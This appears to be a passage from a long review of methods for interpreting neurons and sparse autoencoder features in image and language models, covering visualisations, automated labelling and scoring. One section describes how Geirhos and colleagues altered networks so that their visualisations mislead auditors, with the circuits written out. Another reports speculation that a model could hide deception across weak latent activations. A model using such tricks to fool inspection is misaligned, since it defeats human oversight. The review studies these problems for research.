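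$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r z}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The table uses $r = 0.3$, which means that the impression accounts for only 9% of the variation in activation.

| The two images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 99.9th and 0.1th percentile | 92% |
| 99th and 1st percentile | 85% |
| 95th and 5th percentile | 77% |
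| 85th and 15th percentile | 68% |
| Two images picked at random | 60% |

So a fairly vague impression is enough to score 92% on extreme pairs but does little better than a coin toss on ordinary ones. Real activations aren't exactly normally distributed, but the general point still holds, because large differences in activation are easy to notice and most ordinary pairs differ much less.

The drop in the real experiment seems steeper than the model predicts, since the model's drop is only seven points by the 99th percentile. This may mean that what people learn from extreme images is less relevant at lower percentiles.

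### Networks altered to mislead

The experiments so far assume that nobody has tampered with the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that somebody could alter a network so that its feature visualisations are unrelated to what its units normally do.

Their first method exploits the fact that synthetic images look nothing like photographs. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. Add a detector $E$, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image or the noise it starts from. Then build a new unit $A$ out of two intermediate ones, with $k$ a very large number:

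$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A = B+C$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is zero, $A$ equals $F$, and the new unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero, $A$ equals $D$, and the optimisation produces an image of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, which let them swap the units' visualisations around or make them show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on test photographs fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector occasionally made mistakes.

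The second method needs no detector. Synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a term that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the highest level photographs produce. In another network, ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same synthetic image, with no change in accuracy.

A regulator therefore cannot rely on feature visualisation to check a network that someone else trained. A developer who knew the auditor's method could prepare for it. Sorting photographs does not fully solve the problem, because someone can manipulate a unit's top photographs too, according to later work that Geirhos and colleagues cite. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. An auditor who can inspect the weights might also notice an unexplained detector attached to the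 input.

Somebody had to design and insert these circuits, so they don't imply that unaltered networks contain any. Geirhos and colleagues think the scenario may rarely be plausible in practice, but they present it as proof that a unit's visualisation can fail to reflect its normal behaviour.

They looked for a milder form of the same problem in the unaltered InceptionV1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, so a good synthetic image for "cat" should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. But in roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a class's synthetic image were about as different from those for photographs of that class as the activations for photographs of different classes are from each other. The similarity rose only in the last third.

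This is a reason to doubt that synthetic images show how the network recognises a real cat. But people who saw them still predicted responses to photographs better than chance, so the images have some use. The check also covers only last-layer units and one visualisation method.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's extremes (the inputs that give its highest and lowest activations, and those two activations) can predict its activation for another input. Guessing halfway between the highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method using only the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

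Restricting the kind of function helps surprisingly little. The guarantee still fails if the unit is a plain weighted sum of two or more inputs, and a small example shows why. Let

$$a(\mathbf{x}) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Whatever the weights are, the activation is highest at (1, 1), where it is 1, and lowest at (0, 0), where it is 0. But at (1, 0) it equals $w_1$, which could be almost anything between 0 and 1. The extremes tell us that both inputs raise the activation, and nothing about how much each contributes. If $x_1$ stands for "eye" and $x_2$ for "rest of the face", this is the problem people had with the covered photographs.

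For any set of extreme images, the theorem shows that some possible network has other activations very different from what a reader would expect. This rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that extreme images usually mislead, because training may rarely produce such a network. The human experiments suggest that real units are regular enough for extreme images to be informative, at least about other extreme images. But researchers have to check for this regularity, because the extreme images themselves provide no evidence of it.

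### The cat and car neuron

The best-known polysemantic unit is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that networks consist of meaningful features with understandable connections between them, but acknowledged that polysemantic neurons were a difficulty for this view. If one neuron represented two unrelated things, no single label for it could be right. The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition.

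Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper, withdrew this reading in October 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that researchers, including himself, misread the standard examples of superposition in image networks. He now says neuron 55 detects V shapes, according to *Overturning Everything!* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The pointed face of a fox, a flame and a V-shaped jet of water from a fireboat all activate it. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces have the opposite effect.

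On this account, the mistake came from the old tools. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, and an optimisation that only raises the activation can add whiskers and fur to the synthetic image. A reader then sees an animal and concludes that the neuron detects animals. Cammarata's team changed the regularisers to keep the optimisation closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and looked at images that suppress the neuron as well as those that excite it. The second change fits Borowski and colleagues' finding that people predict better when they see images from both ends of the activation range.

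"V shape" may be a better label than "cats and cars", because it makes predictions that the other label doesn't, and the foxes and flames are evidence for it. But a broad enough description can cover almost any two things, as Cronbach and Meehl's example of hunters and actors showed. A proper test would measure how often the neuron activates for V shapes that contain no animal or vehicle, and whether it stays inactive for cats and cars photographed with no V visible.

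When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. He now attributes this to ordinary flaws in the architecture, which weak tools made look worse. He kept the network's size and training data the same but made architectural changes of a kind that newer networks use to help deep layers learn. He then found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret, though the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several.

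Gao describes an experiment that tests superposition more directly. Cammarata reduced one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks save space by using the same neuron for unrelated things, each of the ten neurons should have responded to an unrelated mix. Instead, one covered curves and rings, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered many kinds of round shape. This is good evidence about that layer, but early layers mostly deal with simple shapes, which may be easier to merge sensibly than the objects in later layers.

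Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation to explain the neurons that still seem to represent several things. On this account, a neuron first responds to one thing and then extends to related things. In Gao's illustration, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things and to things found in fields, and eventually to broccoli. But a long enough chain can link almost any two things. Watching a neuron during training is a better test than inventing a chain afterwards, because the intermediate steps should appear in order. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 to do this, and reports that the least interpretable neurons he could find were extending to related things.

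Cammarata's results are hard to reconcile with those of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who found that newer architectures were no easier to interpret. ConvNeXt was one of the networks on which their participants did worst, yet according to Gao, Cammarata's figure of 99% or more also holds for its last layer. But the two studies measured different things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel picked units from many layers, used older visualisations and asked outsiders to make predictions, while Cammarata's percentages are the share of neurons that researchers could interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledged that a better method of explanation might show their networks to be interpretable. Running their task with Cammarata's images would test this, and including random directions would show whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions.

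*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders applied to the same network found curve detectors missing from the individual neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with a more uniform meaning. According to Gao, Cammarata found that the latents responded to a range several times broader than the original neurons did. Even a successful split would not settle what neuron 55 represents, because a V-shape detector could divide into Vs in cat faces and Vs in cars, and the labels for the whole and the parts would all be accurate.

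Other researchers have had mixed reactions, including to Cammarata's extension of the claim to language models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

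## GPT-2 neurons labelled and scored by GPT-4

The participants in the image experiments could predict a unit's responses without putting what they had noticed into words, but a label has to help someone who never saw the examples. One way to test a label is to give a reader only the label and a new text, and ask how strongly the unit will respond to each word. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated both the writing and the testing of labels in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model, and then used only the label and the new text to predict the neuron's responses.

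### From top excerpts to a score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe most of the procedure, which goes like this for each neuron:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts from the training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Keep the five excerpts that contain the highest activations.
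3. Show GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give GPT-4 only the description and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token of ten new excerpts. Five of them contain top activations, and five are random.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the prediction, and a bar marks an average over all the tokens in the ten excerpts, the score is

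$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are no help in estimating it.

The correlation treats all errors alike, including errors that make no difference to GPT-2's output. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a stricter score that Bills and colleagues also tried. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's next-token probabilities changed. They then divided this by the change from fixing the neuron at its mean activation, and subtracted the ratio from 1. This took a lot of computing, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

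Most of the scores were low, and they fell in later layers. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average of about 0.15. OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports more than 1,000 neurons with labels that scored at least 0.8, but describes most of these neurons as not very interesting. Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, so GPT-4's ability to write labels was not the only problem.

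The choice of neurons as the unit to label may also have contributed to the low scores. Bills and colleagues also started from random directions and adjusted each one in small steps so that its activations better matched what GPT-4 predicted from its label, relabelling it as they went. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that the layer contains directions that a short phrase describes well, but not that GPT-2 uses them, because the procedure looks only for directions that are easy to describe.

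### Top excerpts and random text

The problem with scoring the labels on random text alone is that neurons fire rarely, so ten random excerpts might contain hardly any activations to predict. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores on random text are lower than on the mixture of top and random excerpts. This is expected, because a high score on random text requires predicting moderate activations that the label's writer never saw, while a label that only separates the top excerpts from the rest can still score fairly well on the mixture.

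Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, worked out how much the separation alone is worth. The score splits into two parts:

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the real and predicted averages. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. If the prediction is the same for every token in an excerpt, $\hat\eta = 1$, so the second part vanishes and the score can be at most $\eta$.

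For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, and GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. A rule that predicts 1 throughout the five top excerpts and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 was not told which excerpts were the top ones, so it was not using this rule. But a predictor can score 0.2 without any information about which words a neuron responds to.

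The labels contain some information about their neurons. Chen had a newer model, Jev, predict activations for the same 400 neurons. It scored 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 after Chen shuffled the labels among the neurons.

### Testing the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that scored above 0.8, which ought to be safe from these doubts. They drew 300 at random from about 1,700 such labels, which made up 0.6% of the total. They read each label as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the label describes and on nothing else, and built two sets of sentences to test that claim.

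For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each one. The neuron should activate on all of them. For the second set, Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the label. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

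The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fit their labels (the sensitivity, in this report's terms), and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit the labels (the specificity). Huang and colleagues call these measures precision and recall, respectively. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. Among these 300 labels, the correlation between GPT-4's score and F1 was −0.1, but all the GPT-4 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship would be hard to detect in such a narrow range.

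One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. A neuron for the word "most" activated on "most people" but not on "most talented".

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A neuron that responds strongly to weekdays and very slightly to Philadelphia would therefore score low on their measure of specificity but high on a correlation. The specificity of the invented bridge latent also depended on whether weak activations counted. So the 0.50 may be somewhat too low. Counting weak activations can only raise sensitivity, yet the neurons did not activate at all on 36% of the strings that fit the labels, so many labels were too broad.

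GPT-4's scores could miss an overly broad label because they used so few excerpts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Its top excerpts all contain "2000", so the label can only lose points if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score despite a sensitivity of 0.5. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed the general problem, and in their list of contributions they credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that the labels were too broad.

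Some labels are also hard to test because their scope is unclear. For example, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. More than 30% of all labels contain the vague phrase "related to".

### Swapping activations between sentences

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their labels. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with the right year. If a neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 when the researchers replace the neuron's activation on this sentence with its activation from a sentence about 2000.

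They found no task in which changing one neuron was enough. They therefore swapped groups of neurons whose labels mentioned the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, in tasks that included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. To see whether the labels helped, they chose the groups in three ways:

- by GPT-4's score for a label that named the concept;
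- at random;
- by how well a neuron's activation separated the relevant tokens in the test sentences from the others.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as the random ones. Number neurons had more effect than random ones, but far less than the neurons chosen by their activations on the test sentences. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that ranked highest by those activations accounted for 80% of the effect.

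The comparison somewhat favours the third method, because it had access to the test sentences. But it does show that some neurons had large effects, so the labels didn't fail simply because every neuron was unimportant. Someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles verbs or capitals would have gained almost nothing by using GPT-4's labels to choose neurons.

### Which scores notice a wrong label

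If GPT-4's score can be high for a bad label, it matters which other scores have the same fault. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 scores into one framework. They represent a unit as a list of its activations on a set of inputs, and a label as a list of whether each input fits the label. Each score compares the two lists in a different way.

In their example from the first section, a unit is active on the first three of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. People who see only the three activating pictures will agree that all three show pets and that all three show animals, so "pet" and "animal" both get full marks. Dividing the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do either gives 3/3 for "pet", 3/6 for "animal" and 2/3 for "dog". This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is highest only for the right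 label. (The paper uses "precision" and "recall" in the same way as Huang and colleagues.)

Oikarinen and colleagues derive two tests of a score from this. The missing-labels test takes a correct label and randomly deletes half of the inputs marked as fitting it, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test marks other inputs at random as fitting until the number marked has doubled, which makes the label too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. To pass, it had to fall by at least 0.001 on more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulated units that match their labels perfectly.

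Many scores fail because most units are inactive on nearly all inputs. Suppose a collection of 100,000 pictures contains 1,000 pets, 500 of them dogs, and 1,000 animals that are not pets. A unit has an activation of 1 on every pet and 0 on everything else. The correct label, "pets", gets 1 on every score in the table.

| Score | "Dogs" (too narrow) | "Animals" (too broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.50 | 1 |
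| Sensitivity | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy (share of pictures on which label and unit agree) | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the accuracy on activating and on silent pictures) | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Mean activation on pictures that fit, minus the mean on the rest | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |

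Either mistake barely changes accuracy, because most of that score comes from the 98,000 pictures without animals. Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal that the broad label is wrong, and the difference in means doesn't reveal that the narrow one is. The last four scores in the table passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, as did AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for counting an input as a match varies. The other 13 scores failed at least one test or gave unclear results.

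Bills and colleagues scored labels by correlation, which passes the extra-labels test only on a representative sample. It failed when 25 of the most strongly activating inputs were mixed with 25 random ones. In the example, there is a 78% chance that none of 25 random pictures shows an animal that isn't a pet, in which case the label "animals" gets a perfect correlation. In real networks, extra labels lowered the score for 99.9% of units on a representative sample but only 60% on the mixture.

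Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, using units whose correct labels they knew, such as those in the last layer of a classifier. The result was 0.88 out of 1 for correlation, 0.66 for correlation on the mixture, and 0.67 for specificity.

The tests are fairly easy to pass, since a drop of 0.001 is enough. Researchers also have a practical reason to keep using mixtures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither, in which case no score can measure the label's accuracy. The usual statistical remedy is to oversample the activating inputs and then weight each input to undo the oversampling. A later section covers the effect of such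 base rates.

### Giving the labeller something else to read

GPT-4 wrote each label using only five top excerpts. Later methods change what the labelling model sees or let it request more evidence. The table gives the measured effects of several changes, including some that Bills and colleagues tested.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A simpler prompt that lists the strongest tokens after the plain text (Lee and colleagues) | Average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 writing the labels, and from 0.121 to 0.124 with GPT-4 |
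| More than five top excerpts (Bills and colleagues) | No significant gain |
| Adding excerpts with weaker activations (Bills and colleagues) | Lower scores |
| Having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, then revise the label in light of the real activations (Bills and colleagues) | Higher scores |
| Labels from GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-3.5 (Chen) | 0.098 higher on stored snippets, 0.062 higher on fresh text (the second could be chance) |

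These gains are small compared with the gap between 0.15 and 1. The simpler prompt helped GPT-3.5 but made no clear difference to GPT-4, which suggests that stronger models were already extracting all the information they could from the five excerpts.

The score in the third row comes from a test in which half the excerpts are top ones, so it is weak evidence against using the whole activation range. A label that also covers weaker activations may score lower on the top excerpts and gain little on the random ones, where the neuron is mostly inactive. The result shows that top excerpts produce the best labels for top excerpts, and Bills and colleagues' choice of examples and choice of score reinforced each other.

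Many newer pipelines sample more widely. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four bands of activation strength. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) drop the top examples and use ten random texts that activate the latent and ten random texts that don't. They still didn't trust the labels much, and relabelled the 200 latents that mattered most before drawing conclusions about differences between models. Adding more examples does not seem to help. According to *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), EleutherAI's pipeline does about as well with 10 examples as with 60.

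Random texts on which a unit is silent are too easy a test of whether its label is too broad. EleutherAI points out that if a unit activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Random silent texts hardly ever contain "stop", so they rarely show that the first label is wrong. Near misses, such as texts that contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, can show this. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* tests each label on 20 activating texts, 10 silent ones and 10 on which the activation stays just below the threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses texts that activate a similar latent but not the one in question.

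A unit with several meanings raises a different problem, because the labelling model usually has to return one short phrase. Oikarinen and colleagues allow a label to join concepts with "or", and count a label that names only one of them as too narrow. *Circuit Insights* (2025) looks for the separate causes directly, by tracing which earlier tokens contributed most to each activation and through which attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens). It criticises ordinary labelling because highlighted tokens often lead to descriptions such as "variety of words on variety of topics".

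The most flexible approach lets the labelling model run experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that studies image networks and is built on a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA can fetch a unit's top images, generate new ones from a written description, and edit them, for example by removing the car from a picture of a dog in a car. It can then measure how the activation changes before deciding what to try next. On artificial units with known labels, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools. A later section covers more recent work in which agents describe neurons in Qwen, an open language model.

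### Tests that give away the answer

Having GPT-4 predict an activation for every token is expensive, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced cheaper yes-or-no tests. In one of them, fuzzing, a model reads the label and a text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the label describes the marked tokens. Neuronpedia uses this test with activating texts from across the activation range, which avoids one weakness of Bills and colleagues' score.

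Chen found that the test can also be passed without reading the label. In 1,001 stored runs for GPT-2 small latents, the texts that should get a "no" had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and the others had 1.9. Once told how many marks the "no" texts have, a rule that only counts marks was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models that read the labels.

The models don't seem to have been counting marks, though. When Chen evened out the marks and reran one of the models, its score stayed the same. Chen also did not find that the flaw changed which latents or dictionaries scored higher. But the flaw makes the scores harder to interpret, because 84% is less impressive when a rule that doesn't use the label gets 97%. Chen suggests reporting the best such rule next to every score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that label scores varied mainly because of choices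 about how to build the pipeline, which is another reason not to compare scores from different papers.

A label can also pass a test because the easy part of it is true. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied Boltz-1, which predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They gave a language model four places in proteins where a latent fires and one where it doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The language model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A rule that used only which amino acids the latent fired on was right 36% of the time.

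They then split each of 17 labels into two predictions. A label such as "fires on zinc-coordination residues" specifies both certain amino acids and their place in the protein, and they could check both parts against biologists' annotations. The amino acids were right in all 17 cases. The claim about context held in 11 of the 16 cases where they could test it, even though they compared each latent only with other occurrences of the same amino acids. A single overall score would have hidden the five unsupported claims about context, because those labels still had the right amino acids.

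## Sparse autoencoder features: weak activations and missed cases

GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons may have scored badly because many neurons have no accurate short description. Researchers train sparse autoencoders hoping to get units that do have one. The best early evidence that this works comes from Bricken and colleagues, who took care not to judge their latents by extreme examples alone.

For each unit, they divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal bands and drew examples from all of them. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated the examples without knowing whether a unit was a neuron or a latent. He formed one hypothesis about each unit, then scored each band against it. A band earned points for his confidence in the hypothesis, how closely the examples fitted it, and whether the unit made suitable next tokens more likely. The median neuron scored 0 out of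 14, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median band of a latent scored 12.

The difference is large, though it comes from one rater, 412 bands from 162 units, and a very small model. Two automated comparisons supported this result. In one, the language model Claude used a unit's label to distinguish tokens the unit makes more likely from random tokens. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

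The high activation bands fitted the hypotheses better than the low ones. The Arabic script latent is the clearest case, because a computer can recognise Arabic letters without human judgement. Of all the tokens that activate this latent, 81% are Arabic, but the share is 25% among tokens that barely activate it and 98% among those with an activation above 5. Even the weakest activations carry some information, since Arabic is about 190 times as common among them as in the training text overall, where it makes up 0.13%.

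### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Few concepts are as easy to recognise as Arabic script. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, do the grading. It read about 1,000 passages that activated a latent, from across the activation range, and scored how well the latent's description fitted each one:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The description cleanly identifies the text that activates the latent |
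| 2 | It is only loosely related to that text, or it fits something nearby |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or it fits something farther away in the passage |
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole passage |

They chose four latents for this because their meanings seemed straightforward. One was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, and the grader gave them top marks. The scores fell as the activations weakened, and the weaker examples included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Another latent responded strongly to transport infrastructure such as tunnels and ferries, and weakly to instructions about which holes to put parts through.

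Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge latent's effect on the model by fixing its activation at ten times the highest value they had observed. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the latent's decoder direction is related to the bridge, because they had chosen the label by looking only at texts that activate the latent, and it would normally have been inactive in this conversation. The result doesn't show what the weak activations represent, since a latent that responds weakly to every monument in California could have the same effect when raised far beyond its normal range.

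The researchers had stronger evidence that one latent responds to errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so the label "typos" was too broad. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so "typos in code" was too narrow. When the researchers raised the latent's activation, the model reported an error in a correct program. When they set the activation far below zero, the model responded to a faulty program with the output it would have produced without the fault. The researchers wrote the inputs for these tests to challenge particular labels, which they could not have done just by reading the top examples.

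*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a forum post by a researcher who had also worked on sparse autoencoders, objects to naming latents in this way and compares the name "Golden Gate Bridge" to calling water "the drowning liquid". Judging by eye from the published graph, the researcher estimates that the name describes less than 10% of the latent's activations well, and that the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge by the grader's own standard.

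According to the post, the same latent can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Raising a latent to ten times its maximum uses only the part of its range that the label describes well. Shutting down an AI system whenever the code error latent fires would use the whole range and cause many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real errors, as happened with the invented bridge latent in the first section.

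### Noise or a broader concept

Weak activations that do not fit a latent's label have two main interpretations. They could be noise, in which case the label is right and people should ignore them. Or the latent could represent something broader, of which the labelled concept is only the most extreme case. For example, a latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" might represent something like "famous sights, especially in San Francisco".

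The argument that weak activations are noise starts from superposition. If a model represents more features than it has neurons, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so each feature slightly affects the latents for others. Suppose the bridge latent's encoder row and the direction for some other concept both have length 1 and have a cosine similarity of 0.1. If that concept has a strength of 10 in an input, it adds $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ to the bridge latent's weighted sum. If the latent's offset is too small to cancel this, the latent fires weakly even though the text mentions no bridge. Imperfect training could have a similar effect, because a latent whose direction is slightly off will respond a little to the features it is tilted towards.

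Templeton and colleagues lean towards ignoring very weak activations, since setting them to zero can improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. But they also list reasons weak activations could be meaningful. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The feature's label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weaker activations.

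The topics of the weak examples can't settle the matter, because examples related to the label are expected under both explanations. Other San Francisco landmarks don't look like random noise, but interference would produce them too. Templeton and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tend to have related meanings, so interference should come mostly from related concepts.

Later evidence is ambiguous in the same way. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The texts that activated one latent most strongly were all about nuclear weapons. At weaker activations (1.58 to 2.02 on a scale marked up to 3), it responded to troops going to Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat from Pakistan and other news of international conflict.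 Another latent seemed to represent the Space Shuttle. Its weaker examples included space probes, but also a story in which somebody "shuttled" between places and a mention of the USS Enterprise (one of its top examples was about the shuttle *Enterprise*).

The nuclear weapons latent fits the broader reading quite well. These activations were not tiny, and separating nuclear weapons from other conflicts would do little to help a model that only has to recognise world news. The shuttle latent fits less well, because no sensible concept covers both space probes and the verb "shuttled". The design of the autoencoder may also have contributed. It uses exactly 8 of its 6,144 latents for every token, so a latent might activate weakly only because one of the 8 places has to be filled. Kerrigan and colleagues describe low activations as noisier and less important.

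A better test is whether the model uses the weak activations. Researchers could set only those to zero and see what the model gets wrong. If it became worse at predicting text about other San Francisco landmarks, the label would be too narrow. If nothing changed, the weak activations would be noise for practical purposes. Templeton and colleagues mention a small loss of reconstruction accuracy, but this does not answer the question, because a small change to a layer's activations can greatly change the model's output.

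When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic got worse both where the latent was near its maximum and where it was at about half that level, though less in the second case. This supports treating moderate activations as real, but is little evidence about those near zero. According to a reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, removing small activations harms a model's predictions, but less than removing large ones. The reply also raises the possibility that a model might represent deception through the weak activations of several other latents when they occur together. None of those latents' top examples would mention deception, so a search for a deception latent could miss it. The reply notes that the experiments with the code error latent are some evidence against this possibility, because changing that one latent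 was enough to change how the model treated errors.

The choice between noise and a broader concept is too simple for some latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines latents in Gemma 2 that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Several have clear functions. Some track position within a sentence or paragraph, and removing others changes how confident the model's next-token predictions are. Such latents are hard to label from the texts that activate them, and they could easily be mistaken for by-products of training.

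The strangest latents seemed to change their meaning from text to text. Sun and colleagues describe a pair with nearly opposite directions. In an article about the sale of a casino, one was active on facts about the casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another article, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference. When the researchers steered the model towards one latent of such a pair, the model's continuation tended to move to the subject on which that latent had been active in the same text. A language model then judged which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best to steering, it judged 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

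Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might still represent some general property that people find hard to describe. If the latents instead mark the current topic, no list of top examples could lead to a correct label, because each example would come from a different text and show a different topic.

### Silence on apostrophes and Arabic prefixes

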